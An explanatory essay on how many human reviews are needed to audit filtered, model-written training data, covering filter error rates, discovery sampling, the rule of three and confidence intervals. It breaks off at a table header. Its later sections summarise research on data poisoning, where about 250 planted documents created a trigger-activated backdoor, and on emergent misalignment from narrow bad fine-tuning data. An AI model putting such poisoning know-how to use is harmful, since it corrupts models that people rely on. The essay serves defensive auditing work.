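# Sample sizes and statistical design for human audits of automatically filtered data

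## What is audited, and what counts as an error?

In a human audit of filtered training data, people read a random sample of the text that an automatic filter has approved, and use the errors they find to estimate how many remain in the rest. Such audits are needed because developers now train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, partly on text written by a language model. A model answers a question, then rewrites its answer to fit a set of written principles. An automatic filter keeps some of the rewritten answers, and the developer trains a model on those.

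These collections contain thousands to tens of millions of items, and a team of reviewers may check a few hundred or a few thousand. Before anyone can calculate whether that is enough, someone has to decide which items the sample is drawn from and what makes an item wrong.

### From a prompt to a training example

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, sets out the basic pattern, in which a model critiques and rewrites its own answers. The researchers began with red-team prompts, which are requests designed to bait a model into a harmful reply. In their worked example, a user wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a fictitious app. The researchers then give the same model a fixed instruction to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer. The model replies that hacking someone's wifi invades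 their privacy and may be against the law. They give it a second instruction to rewrite the answer, and it advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.

That rewritten answer is a *revision*. The researchers pair it with the original prompt to make a training example. This pair has the same form as the original pair, so the model can critique and revise it again.

Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each round of revision. They used 182,831 prompts, of which people wrote 42,496 and a model generated 140,335. Four revisions per prompt gave 731,324 revisions in total. The supervised stage had no filter, so the model trained on revisions from every round, good or bad.

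Bai and colleagues judged the quality of the revisions partly by inspection. The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content, and later ones sometimes helped further, but the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated even when the revision was an improvement. They also scored the revisions with a preference model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Harmlessness scores rose with each round, though the team warned that such scores become less reliable at the high end. Crowdworkers made more than 18,000 comparisons of the finished models in conversation but never graded the revisions. None of these checks can distinguish a set in which 1% of the revisions were unfit (about 7,300 items) from one in which 10% were (about 73,000).

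### Filters in current use

The rewriting step has survived, and developers now often put a filter after it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, described how Anthropic built a set of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. They split Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave, into sections. A model then

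1. invented scenarios,
2. drafted a prompt for each,
3. reviewed and improved the prompt,
4. answered it under an instruction to follow the constitution, and
5. read the whole exchange beside the relevant section and rewrote the answer.

The last rewrite improved the trained model's behaviour more than the prompt rewrite did. For a larger collection of synthetic documents, the team ended the pipeline by rewriting each document, scoring it for consistency with the constitution, and filtering by that score. They noted in the rewriting prompt that a later step would remove any document still inconsistent with the constitution.

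An automatic filter can be consistent and still be wrong. In the same work, Kutasov and colleagues filtered transcripts of a model facing temptation in two ways, using either a model as judge or a preference model's score. Training on the preference model's selection worked worse than training on the judge's. They suspect that the preference model of the time was poor at recognising good behaviour in those situations.

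Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, adapted this pipeline and described the filter in more detail. One model, Claude Opus 5, wrote nearly all the documents, rewrote them and scored them. It rated each advice conversation from 0 to 10 for alignment with the constitution and for realism, and flagged refusals and mentions of a particular AI product. The researchers read a pilot sample by hand to set the minimum scores, which they then froze at 9 for alignment and 8 for realism. Fictional stories needed 8 for both consistency and quality. Further rules removed placeholder text, invented links and overused stock phrases. Of the 4,000 advice scenarios, 1,960 (49%) became training records, as did 16,321 of the 18,000 story drafts (91%). The researchers did not publish an estimate from the hand-read sample of how many bad records passed the thresholds.

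Many of those losses had causes other than bad values, mainly the model's refusal to draft some prompts, the rules against naming AI products, and the caps on stock phrases. Anyone who later reads the discarded data may therefore find decent answers that were rejected for mentioning Claude.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used a judge at a different point. Its generator wrote short first-person reflections on the values at stake in ordinary documents, for use in pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. These are annotations rather than revisions, but checking them poses the same problem. Six reviewers, all co-authors, wrote 120 reviews of 83 reflections. The team then took a judge model's prompt through about 50 versions, until its verdicts matched the human ones roughly 80% of the time, and froze the prompt. The judge rated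 each reflection from 1 to 5 on relevance, specificity, grounding in the constitution, and voice, and accepted it if the mean was at least 4 and every score was above 2.

The frozen judge accepted 95.4% of the winning generator's reflections on a test pool of 5,000 documents. That generator then annotated 51.4 million documents. The judge helped to choose the generator and tune its prompt, which is a weaker safeguard than checking every item before training.

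### How many errors get past a filter

The error rate after filtering depends first on how many revisions were bad before filtering. *Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the few published figures on this. Three models revised their own answers to 1,000 adversarial prompts by two methods. One was the 2022 critique-and-revise loop, run four times. The other, introduced in the paper, was a single critique and revision against articles of the French penal code. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in separate runs, then judged whether each revised answer was still harmful.

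| Model revising its answers | Still harmful after Constitutional AI (GPT-5 / Gemini judge) | Still harmful after Statutory AI (GPT-5 / Gemini judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% / 19.2% | 3.6% / 9.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 29.5% / 42.8% | 21.8% / 30.3% |
| Qwen 30B | 14.9% / 19.2% | 5.0% / 6.8% |

These numbers should be read with caution because the prompts were deliberately hard. GPT-5 judged 57% to 81% of the first answers harmful, so a milder mix of prompts would probably leave fewer bad revisions. The two judges also differ by as much as 13 points on the same answers.

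In the table, Delage and colleagues also report a second score for each method, which rewards removing harm while staying useful. In all twelve cases the two scores add up to exactly 100%, which would be unlikely if they came from separate questions. Perhaps one was simply the complement of the other, in which case some of the "harmful" answers may only have been evasive. The table is decent evidence that bad revisions can be common before filtering, but its exact rates are unreliable.

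Suppose that 15% of revisions are bad before filtering, which is close to two of the results for the 2022 method. Assume also that a fairly good filter stops 90% of the bad revisions and 5% of the good ones. Out of every 1,000 revisions, 150 are bad and 15 of those get through, along with 807.5 of the 850 good ones. About 1.8% of the accepted revisions (15 / 822.5) are therefore bad.

In general, let *b* be the share of revisions that are bad before filtering, *s* the share of bad revisions that the filter stops, and *f* the share of good revisions that it stops. The bad-acceptance rate *p* is then

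p = b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

Now fix the accepted set at 100,000 revisions. To fill it, the pipeline has to produce about 121,580, which fall into four groups:

| | Accepted | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good revisions | 98,176 | 5,167 | 103,343 |
| Bad revisions | 1,824 | 16,413 | 18,237 |
| Total | 100,000 | 21,580 | 121,580 |

The 1,824 items in the bottom left are the *bad acceptances*, revisions in the accepted set that a careful reviewer applying the written standard would reject. They make up 1.8% of the accepted set, 1.5% of all revisions and 10% of the bad revisions, and a careless writer could report any of the three as "the error rate". *p* is the first of these, which describes the data the model will train on.

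The gap between 1.5% and 1.8% matters little with a lenient filter, but a strict filter makes the difference larger and more important. If only half of all drafts pass, as with Lowet and Kurzeja's advice scenarios, one bad acceptance per hundred drafts means two per hundred accepted items.

The rate *p* depends far more on the share of bad revisions the filter stops and on the generator's error rate than on the share of good revisions lost. If the filter stops 80% of bad revisions instead of 90%, *p* doubles to 3.6%. If it loses 20% of good revisions instead of 5%, *p* rises only to 2.2%. With the original filter but a weaker generator that gets 29.5% of its revisions wrong, *p* reaches 4.2%.

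Which of these quantities an audit can estimate depends on where its sample comes from. A random sample of all 121,580 revisions estimates the generator's error rate, which is about 15%. A sample of only the accepted revisions estimates *p*, but it cannot show whether the filter works well or the generator rarely errs, since a generator with a 1.8% error rate and no filter would give the same result. A sample of the discarded revisions estimates what share of them were good (24% in this example). Estimating the share of bad revisions that the filter stops requires samples of both accepted and discarded revisions.

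Minder and colleagues ran into this limit with a different tool, a classifier that rated how harmful their source documents were. They had another model re-rate 975 documents from the classifier's most severe category, which confirmed 2.7% of them. A second sample of 1,000 documents came from the next two categories down. The classifier had flagged every document in both samples, so, as the researchers point out, the exercise revealed many false alarms but could not measure how many harmful documents the classifier had missed.

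### Writing a standard that reviewers can apply

The definition of a bad acceptance depends on the phrase "the written standard". A constitution is seldom enough, because it describes good conduct in general without specifying how to grade a particular answer. Factory inspectors faced the same problem long ago, and their vocabulary works well here. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) lists "data or records" among the things its methods apply to.

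A standard must first define the unit of review, which is the item that gets one verdict. For revisions, the natural unit is one revised answer, read together with the prompt and any system instructions that the model will see with it in training. The 2022 data contain 731,324 units if each revision is counted separately, or 182,831 if a prompt and its four revisions count as one.

The audited unit should also match what goes into training. The judge used by Minder and colleagues scored two versions of every reflection, one in the first person and one in the third, and rejected the pair if either contained a serious fault. Only the first-person version went into the main training runs, so some of the 4.6% that the judge rejected on the test pool may have failed because of faults in the third-person version.

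A faulty item can have more than one fault. The Department of Defense calls any departure from the requirements a defect, and a unit with one or more defects a defective. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current international standard, makes the same distinction with the terms "nonconformity" and "nonconforming item". A revision with three separate faults therefore counts as one bad acceptance, and the total number of faults has no fixed relation to *p*.

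Faults also differ in severity. The 1989 standard sorts them into critical defects, which experience suggests would endanger people; major defects, which are likely to make the product fail or become much less usable; and minor defects, which hardly affect its use. A version of this classification for revisions might read as follows.

| Class | Meaning for a revision | Example from the wifi prompt | Bad acceptance? |
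|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Gives practical help with serious harm | Working instructions for breaking into the network | Yes |
| Major | Breaks the standard in a way that would teach the wrong behaviour | Says that hacking is fine if the neighbour never notices | Yes |
| Minor | Departs from the standard with little effect on what a model would learn | Sound advice in a clumsy stock phrase | No, but reviewers record it |

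Auditors class each revision by its worst defect. Separate classes let a developer tolerate some major defects but hardly any critical ones. The Department of Defense permits separate limits for separate groups of defects, and ISO has a clause specifically for critical classes. The line between major and minor defects is a judgement about training, and reasonable developers could draw it elsewhere. For example, a revision that answers the wifi request with only "I can't answer that" is harmless, so it has no defect under a standard concerned only with harm. But it has a major defect under the aims of Bai and colleagues, who wanted a model that explains its objections instead of evading.

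That example is easy to judge once someone has written down the answer, and a good standard consists largely of such answers. The judge prompt of Minder and colleagues shows the level of detail required. Reflections on harmful material had to cite the relevant article of the constitution. Sexual violence and hate speech counted as harmful material even in fiction, but figures of speech, exaggeration and routine fist fights in fiction did not. A reflection failed if it cited nothing where a citation was required, but only lost points if it cited some of the relevant articles and missed others.

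The rules will still leave some items undecided, so the standard needs a default for them. Reviewers might pass a doubtful item to a second reader and count it as bad if the doubt remains. The default can greatly change the result. If a sample of 500 contains 6 clearly bad revisions and 9 that nobody can settle, the observed error rate is 1.2% if the nine are counted as good and 3.0% if they are counted as bad. The default has to be written down before the review starts, because a developer who had already seen these figures could choose the default that gives the preferred rate.

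The rest of the standard should also stay fixed during an audit. Minder and colleagues were still changing their guidelines while reviews came in, so they describe their agreement figures as illustrative. This was sensible for developing a judge, but in an audit it would mean that the first hundred items and the last hundred were judged by different criteria.

### Auditing a dataset and auditing the process behind it

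A developer with 100,000 accepted revisions may want to know whether to train on them, or whether the pipeline that made them can be left to make the next 100,000. The statistician W. Edwards Deming called the first kind of study enumerative and the second analytic. The Deming Institute's *Enumerative and Analytic Studies* refers to his 1953 paper on the distinction.

A random sample of the finished set is enough to answer the first question. Every item had the same chance of selection and the conclusion covers only those items, so it does not matter how the revisions were produced or whether the pipeline behaved consistently. The second question is about revisions that do not exist yet, so no sample can include them. Even a team that read all 100,000 revisions would still have to assume that the next set will resemble this one.

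Industrial standards state this assumption. ISO designed its scheme for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process, and requires users to apply it separately to each process if there are several. The Department of Defense allows users to apply its plans to an isolated batch, but cautions them to check first how likely the chosen plan is to pass a batch at each quality level.

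The assumption can easily fail for model-written data. Kutasov and colleagues used whatever frontier model was available at the time for each step of their advice pipeline, so a new model changes the process even if nobody edits a prompt. A new version of the constitution or a different mix of topics would also change it.

The 95.4% acceptance rate in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* is evidence about the generation process. The researchers measured it on a test pool of 5,000 documents before generating the 51.4 million reflections. At that rate, the judge would have rejected about 2.4 million of them. But the researchers had balanced the pool across levels of harmfulness, and the generator did worse on the most harmful documents (about 91% accepted) than on benign ones (at least 96%). The rate for the full set therefore depends on its mix of documents, and the direct way to estimate it would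 have been to judge a random sample of the finished reflections.

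## How many reviews does it take to detect a given error rate?

The number of reviews needed depends on whether the developer wants to detect bad acceptances or measure how common they are. Detection means finding at least one bad item if the rate has reached some level that matters. Estimating the rate to within a useful margin can easily take five times as many reviews. The calculations below assume that reviewers make no mistakes, and a later section corrects for reviewer error.

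### Finding at least one bad item

If a share *p* of a large accepted set is bad, an item drawn at random is good with probability 1 − p. The chance that all *n* items in a random sample are good is (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one bad item) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose 1% of the revisions are bad and a team reads 100 of them. The chance that all 100 are good is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Samples of this size contain one bad revision on average, but some contain two or three, and many contain none.

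To find the sample size that gives a 95% chance of detection, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

*Planning*, a chapter on sample sizes for financial audits, gives the same formula for an auditor who expects no errors in the sample. If the auditor can tolerate misstatements in at most 3% of a company's records, the formula gives a sample size of 99. The sample sizes for other rates are as follows.

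| True rate of bad items | Reviews for a 95% chance of detection | Reviews for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Errors that are ten times rarer need about ten times as many reviews. If a review takes five minutes, 299 reviews take about 25 hours and 29,956 take about 2,500. Raising the chance of detection from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more reviews. In every row of the 95% column, the sample contains just under three bad items on average (e.g. 299 × 1% = 2.99).

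Auditors call this approach discovery sampling. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes auditors who start by presuming that an inventory complies with the rules, so a single failure is unusual and often triggers action. *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, applies the idea to surfaces. Inspectors divide a surface into equal cells and calculate the chance that a random sample will include at least one unacceptable cell.

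That presumption of innocence suits critical defects, such as working instructions for a serious crime, where finding even one would be a reason to stop and investigate. Discovery sampling is less useful for defects the developer already expects. In the earlier example of a filter that let through 1.8% bad revisions, a sample of 299 would contain about five of them on average, so the developer would learn nothing new from finding one.

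### When the size of the dataset matters

The formula assumes a reviewer could draw the same item more than once, but reviewers don't read the same item twice. In a small batch, each good item they remove slightly raises the share of bad items among those left, so they need fewer reviews than the formula suggests.

The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes sampling without replacement. If a batch of *N* items contains *B* bad ones, the chance that a sample of *n* misses them all is

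[(N − B) / N] × [(N − B − 1) / (N − 1)] × … × [(N − B − n + 1) / (N − n + 1)].

If a batch of 1,000 items contains 10 bad ones, the chance of finding none of them first drops below 5% at 258 reviews, compared with 299 under the simpler formula that ignores batch size. The difference is smaller at a 3% error rate, where *Planning* gives 94 reviews instead of 99 for a population of 1,000.

Multiplying out hundreds of fractions is tedious without a computer. Aslam, Popa and Rivest therefore worked out an approximation for election officials who have only a hand-held calculator. For a detection probability *c*, it is

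n ≈ [N − (B − 1)/2] × [1 − (1 − c)^(1/B)].

For the batch above, the approximation gives 257.7, which rounds up to the exact answer of 258. For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad item when 1% are bad, the required sample grows very little as the set gets larger.

| Items in the accepted set | Bad items (1%) | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 298 |
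| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 299 |

The same 299 reviews would be enough for the 51.4 million reflections that Minder and colleagues generated. If 1% of items are bad, each random draw has a 1% chance of picking a bad one, whether there are ten bad items or half a million. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a manual from the office that audits the US government for Congress, rejects the ideas that a larger population needs a larger sample and that a sample must be a fixed percentage of the population.

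The manual includes a correction for small populations, which divides the initial sample size n by 1 + n/N, where N is the population size. It reduces a sample of 100 to 91 in a population of 1,000, and to 99 in a population of 10,000. GAO advises auditors to ignore it when the sample is 5% of the population or less. But this correction is meant for margins of error and does not work for detection. It would cut the 299 reviews for a batch of 1,000 to about 230, and 230 reviews would find at least one of the 10 bad items only 93% of the time.

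Dataset size matters a great deal, however, if the developer is worried about a fixed number of bad items instead of a rate. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 10 bad items, reviewers must read about 26% of the set, which is 258 items out of 1,000 but about 25,900 out of 100,000. The chance of finding a single bad item equals the share of the set reviewed, so a 95% chance requires reading 95% of the data, and random sampling is therefore a poor way to find a few dangerous items in a large collection.

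### What it means to find none

Suppose the team has now read its *n* revisions and all of them were good. The true rate could still be above zero, but a high rate would rarely produce such a sample. The upper confidence bound is the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time, which means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for *p*. Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small, the answer is approximately

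p = 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* It puts the upper bound on the error rate at 1% after 300 reviews that find no errors, and at 0.1% after 3,000. The approximation is good for samples above about 30, and even for 20 reviews it gives 15%, compared with an exact figure of 14%.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) used the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to check surgeons' claims about keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the published series they selected had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the injury rate still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, because some series were so small.

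The upper bound is not an estimate of the error rate. As Eypasch and colleagues point out, a small series of operations has a higher bound than a large one, but this does not mean the operation was riskier in the small series. Similarly, if 300 clean reviews of one filter's output give a bound of 1% and 3,000 of another's give 0.1%, the difference reflects only the number of reviews.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe a case in which treating the upper bound on an error rate as an estimate would have understated a baby's risk of disease. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the test's false-positive rate at 3 in 13,000. Using that bound as the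 rate gives a 1.8% chance that the baby had the disorder, whereas the researchers' best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, gives 5.3%.

A developer could make a similar mistake when replacing a filter. If an audit of 300 items found no errors by the old filter, and the developer enters its error rate as 1%, almost any replacement will look like a large improvement.

*Confidence Probability versus Detection Probability*, another Livermore report, distinguishes two probabilities that auditors may confuse. The first is the chance, before the draw, that the sample will include a defective item if more than 5 of 100 items are defective, which an auditor can set at 95%. The second is the probability, after a clean sample, that no more than 5 are defective. The two can differ considerably, because the second depends on what the auditor believed before sampling. "95% confidence" therefore doesn't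 mean a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound.

For example, suppose a developer knows that the bad-acceptance rate is either 1% or 0.1%. A sample of 299 would be clean 5.0% of the time at the higher rate and 74% of the time at the lower one. If the two rates seemed equally likely before the audit, a clean sample leaves a 6% chance that the rate is 1%. But if the developer had good reason to think the higher rate was 90% likely, perhaps because earlier batches had been that bad, the same sample leaves a 38% chance. The rule of three gives the same bound in both cases.

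Prior knowledge can also lower the upper bound on the error rate when a review finds no errors. Winkler and colleagues take an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which none of 167 patients reacted badly to a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up in medical images. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. The older agent caused serious reactions in about 0.15% of patients, and an analyst who starts by assuming that the new one is probably similar gets a 95% upper limit of 0.11%.

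Winkler and colleagues show that the limit for these same 167 patients can range from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on which of several standard ways of expressing ignorance the analyst chooses. An audit report should therefore give the sample size, the number of bad items found and the bound, and state any prior assumptions separately so that readers can substitute their own.

A clean sample also provides very little evidence about rates well below its bound. If 0.01% of the items in a set are bad, a 299-item sample will contain no bad items 97% of the time. The rule of three also does not limit the number of bad items in the next sample. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, criticise the belief that three is a reasonable upper limit for the number of events in future data. If the true rate were equal to the bound of 3/n, a second sample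 of the same size would contain more than three bad items about 35% of the time.

### When the sample contains a few bad items

The method behind the rule of three also works when reviewers find bad items. The upper bound is the error rate at which a sample of the same size would contain the number they found, or fewer, only 5% of the time.

When bad items are rare, the number in a sample of *n* items approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number, λ = np, where *p* is the error rate. The chance of finding none is e^(−λ), and the chance of finding exactly one is λe^(−λ). If reviewers find one bad item, the 95% upper bound on λ is the value at which the chance of finding at most one is 5%. Solving e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.05 gives λ = 4.74, so the upper bound on the error rate is about 4.74/n. The last two columns below give the exact binomial bounds.

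| Bad items found | Approximate upper bound | Bound for 300 reviews | Bound for 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 1.0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 1.6% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 2.1% | 0.63% |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 2.6% | 0.77% |

One bad item in a sample of 300 is an observed error rate of 0.33%, but the rate in the full set could plausibly be almost five times as high. A developer who expects a few errors can allow for them by taking a larger sample. In the example from *Planning* with a 3% limit, the auditor needs 99 items if the sample must contain no errors, 157 if it may contain one and 208 if it may contain two. The auditor has to choose how many errors to allow before looking at the sample.

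### Confidence intervals for small rates

An upper bound is enough for someone who only wants to know how bad the data could be. To measure the rate, an auditor needs limits on both sides. Many textbooks teach the Wald interval for this purpose. If reviewers find *x* bad items in *n*, the observed rate is p̂ = x/n and the 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n].

This formula gives a misleading interval when the sample contains no errors, because it calculates the uncertainty from the observed error rate. In that case p̂ is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% and implies that the whole set has no errors, regardless of how many items reviewers check.

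The Wald interval is also unreliable when reviewers do find errors. A 95% interval should contain the true rate in about 95% of samples. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that when the true rate is 0.5%, the Wald interval contains it in 94.5% of samples of 591 observations, but in only 79.2% of samples of 592.

One extra review can do this because the number of bad items has to be a whole number. With one bad item in 591 reviews, the interval reaches just above 0.5% and includes the true rate, but with one in 592 it ends just below 0.5%. About 15% of samples of this size contain exactly one bad item, and all of their intervals now miss the true rate. Adding more reviews does not reliably solve the problem, as the success rate climbs back to 94.8% at 953 reviews and drops to 85.2% at 954.

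The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this by using the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the error rate at which a sample would contain *x* or more bad items 2.5% of the time, or zero if *x* is zero. Its upper limit is the error rate at which a sample would contain *x* or fewer bad items 2.5% of the time. In Excel, the lower limit is BETA.INV(0.025, x, n−x+1) and the upper limit is BETA.INV(0.975, x+1, n−x). The interval contains the true error rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

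The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation, but calculates the uncertainty at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z√n/(n + z²)] × √[p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n)].

The first term is close to the sample's error rate after adding two bad items and two good ones. This moves the centre of the interval away from zero and keeps its width positive even when the sample has no bad items. The three methods give these results for a sample of 385.

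| Bad items in 385 | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.99% | 0% to 0.95% |
| 1 | −0.25% to 0.77% | 0.05% to 1.46% | 0.01% to 1.44% |
| 4 | 0.03% to 2.05% | 0.40% to 2.64% | 0.28% to 2.64% |

When reviewers find no bad items, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 0.95%, higher than the 0.78% from the rule of three. This is because the two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, whereas the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end. Either method is legitimate, but the auditor should say which one they used.

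Statisticians disagree about which interval is best. Brown and colleagues call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" because it is wider than necessary, so a 95% interval often contains the true error rate much more than 95% of the time. They prefer Wilson's interval or a Bayesian alternative for samples of up to 40, and a simplified version of Wilson's for larger ones. They would accept Clopper–Pearson only where someone insists on guaranteed coverage of at least 95%.

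Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) reach the opposite conclusion for people checking labelled datasets in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*. They recommend exact Clopper–Pearson-style intervals, calculated from the hypergeometric distribution when batches are small. They prefer a slightly larger sample to a method that might be unreliable at low error rates.

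For an audit of harmful training data, Klie and colleagues seem to have the better case, at least for the upper limit. After a clean sample of n items, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit is about 2.7/n. A true error rate at that limit would produce a clean sample 6.7% of the time, so the method exceeds its stated 5% risk in the case where a developer most needs the limit to be reliable. Tuyl and colleagues found that Clopper–Pearson is the only popular non-Bayesian method that leads to the rule of three.

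### Why 385 reviews is a poor default

Many sample-size calculators suggest 385 items, and a later section looks at published audits that used this number or something close to it. The figure comes from rearranging the Wald formula. If *m* is the margin of error, then m = z√[p(1 − p)/n], and so

n = z² × p(1 − p) / m².

With 95% confidence, a margin of 5 percentage points and an assumed rate p of 50%, the required sample size is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 384.1, which rounds up to 385. Because p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, the margin will be no wider if the true rate is different. GAO recommends 50% when the auditor has no other estimate.

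A margin of error of five points makes sense for an opinion poll, where a result of 48% give or take five points is informative. It is much less useful for errors that affect about 1% of items, because the true rate could be anything from zero to 6%. Entering a more realistic rate into the sample-size formula does not help if the margin stays at five points. For a rate of 1%, the formula recommends just 16 reviews, and a sample that small would contain no bad items 85% of the time.

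Suppose reviewers read 385 revisions and find 4 bad ones, an observed rate of 1.04%. The Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.28% to 2.64%. In an accepted set of 100,000 revisions, that is about 280 to 2,640 bad ones. If the developer's tolerable rate is 1%, the true rate could be well below the limit or more than double it.

A sample of 385 is more useful for detection. It has a 95% chance of containing at least one bad item if the true error rate is 0.78%, but only a 32% chance if the rate is 0.1%. Auditors should base the size of a detection sample on the error rate they need to detect, not on a margin of error designed for rates near 50%.

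Smaller samples are common in practice. Klie and colleagues report that people who check annotations mostly choose their sample sizes without justification. For a batch of 1,000 in which 5% of labels are wrong, they calculate a margin of error of about 4 percentage points with 100 reviews and 2.75 with 200. They consider margins this wide too imprecise to be useful.

A better approach is to set the margin as a fraction of the rate. Suppose the developer wants to measure the rate to within half its true value, so that 1% would mean 1% give or take 0.5 points. Substituting m = p/2 into the formula gives

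n = 4z²(1 − p)/p,

or about 15.4/p for small rates. The sample then has to be large enough to contain about 15 bad items on average, compared with three for a 95% chance of detection.

| True rate | Reviews to detect it (95% chance) | Reviews to measure it to within half its value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 292 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,522 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,058 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 15,351 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 153,643 |

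The measurement column is a planning guide, because it still relies on the normal approximation. If reviewers read 1,522 items and find 15 bad ones, the exact interval is 0.55% to 1.62%, which extends slightly further above the estimate than the developer asked for. The figures also assume a very large dataset. In a set of 100,000, GAO's correction reduces the 153,643 reviews in the last row to about 60,600, so measuring a rate of 0.01% this precisely would still require reading more than half of the data.

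## What error rate should the audit be able to detect?

The formulas in the last section give the number of reviews needed to detect a chosen error rate. That rate should be the *tolerable rate*, the bad-acceptance rate above which the developer should not use the data as it stands. The tolerable rate depends on how bad revisions affect a model trained on them, so it can't be derived from statistics alone.

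Some of the harm from bad data grows with its share of the dataset. If 20% of a model's training examples contain wrong medical advice, the model will probably give more of it than if 2% do. Other harm depends on the number of bad items, almost regardless of how much good data there is. Auditing a large dataset for this second kind of harm requires a far larger sample.

### When a fixed number of bad items is enough

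The main evidence that harm can depend on the number of harmful documents, rather than their share of the data, comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

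The extra clean text made little difference. At every model size, 250 planted documents were enough to create the backdoor, and 100 were not. In the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later, shorter stage in which developers train an existing model on example answers such as revisions. When they varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of planted examples.

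These were inserted deliberately, and all taught the same response to the same trigger. Ordinary filter errors are unlikely to be so uniform, so the result doesn't show that 250 of them would be dangerous. In one set of experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, and the researchers did not test whether backdoors survive the full training that a commercial model receives. The result matters most to a developer who fears sabotage, or whose filter has a blind spot that could let through hundreds of nearly identical errors.

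By the hand-calculator formula in the last section, an auditor needs to read about 3/B of the dataset to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of *B* bad items, when *B* is large. For 250 bad items, that is about 1.2% of the dataset, whatever its size. The last column below shows the chance of finding at least one of the same 250 items with a sample of 299, which is enough to detect a 1% error rate.

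| Items in the dataset | Share that is bad | Reviews for a 95% chance | Chance that 299 reviews find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 1,190 | 53% |
| 731,324 | 0.034% | 8,710 | 10% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0025% | 119,100 | 0.7% |

The middle row uses the number of revisions that Bai and colleagues produced in 2022. At five minutes per review, the first row takes about 100 hours and the last row about 9,900. Even these figures assume that reviewers will recognise a planted item when they read it, which may be false if someone wrote it to pass screening.

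### Experiments that vary the share of bad data

When harm grows with the share of bad data, an obvious way to measure it is to vary the proportion of good and bad examples, train a separate model on each mix and compare the results. Several groups have done this while studying *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts to behave badly on unrelated questions.

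In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, then asked it 44 questions that might draw out malicious or unethical answers. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples contained subtly wrong health advice, but with insecure code it took 75%.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, used the same model and number of examples, but tested the model on questions from the subject it was trained on. The table shows how many of roughly 100 answers were poor or dangerous for models trained on obviously wrong examples.

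| Share of training examples that were wrong | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
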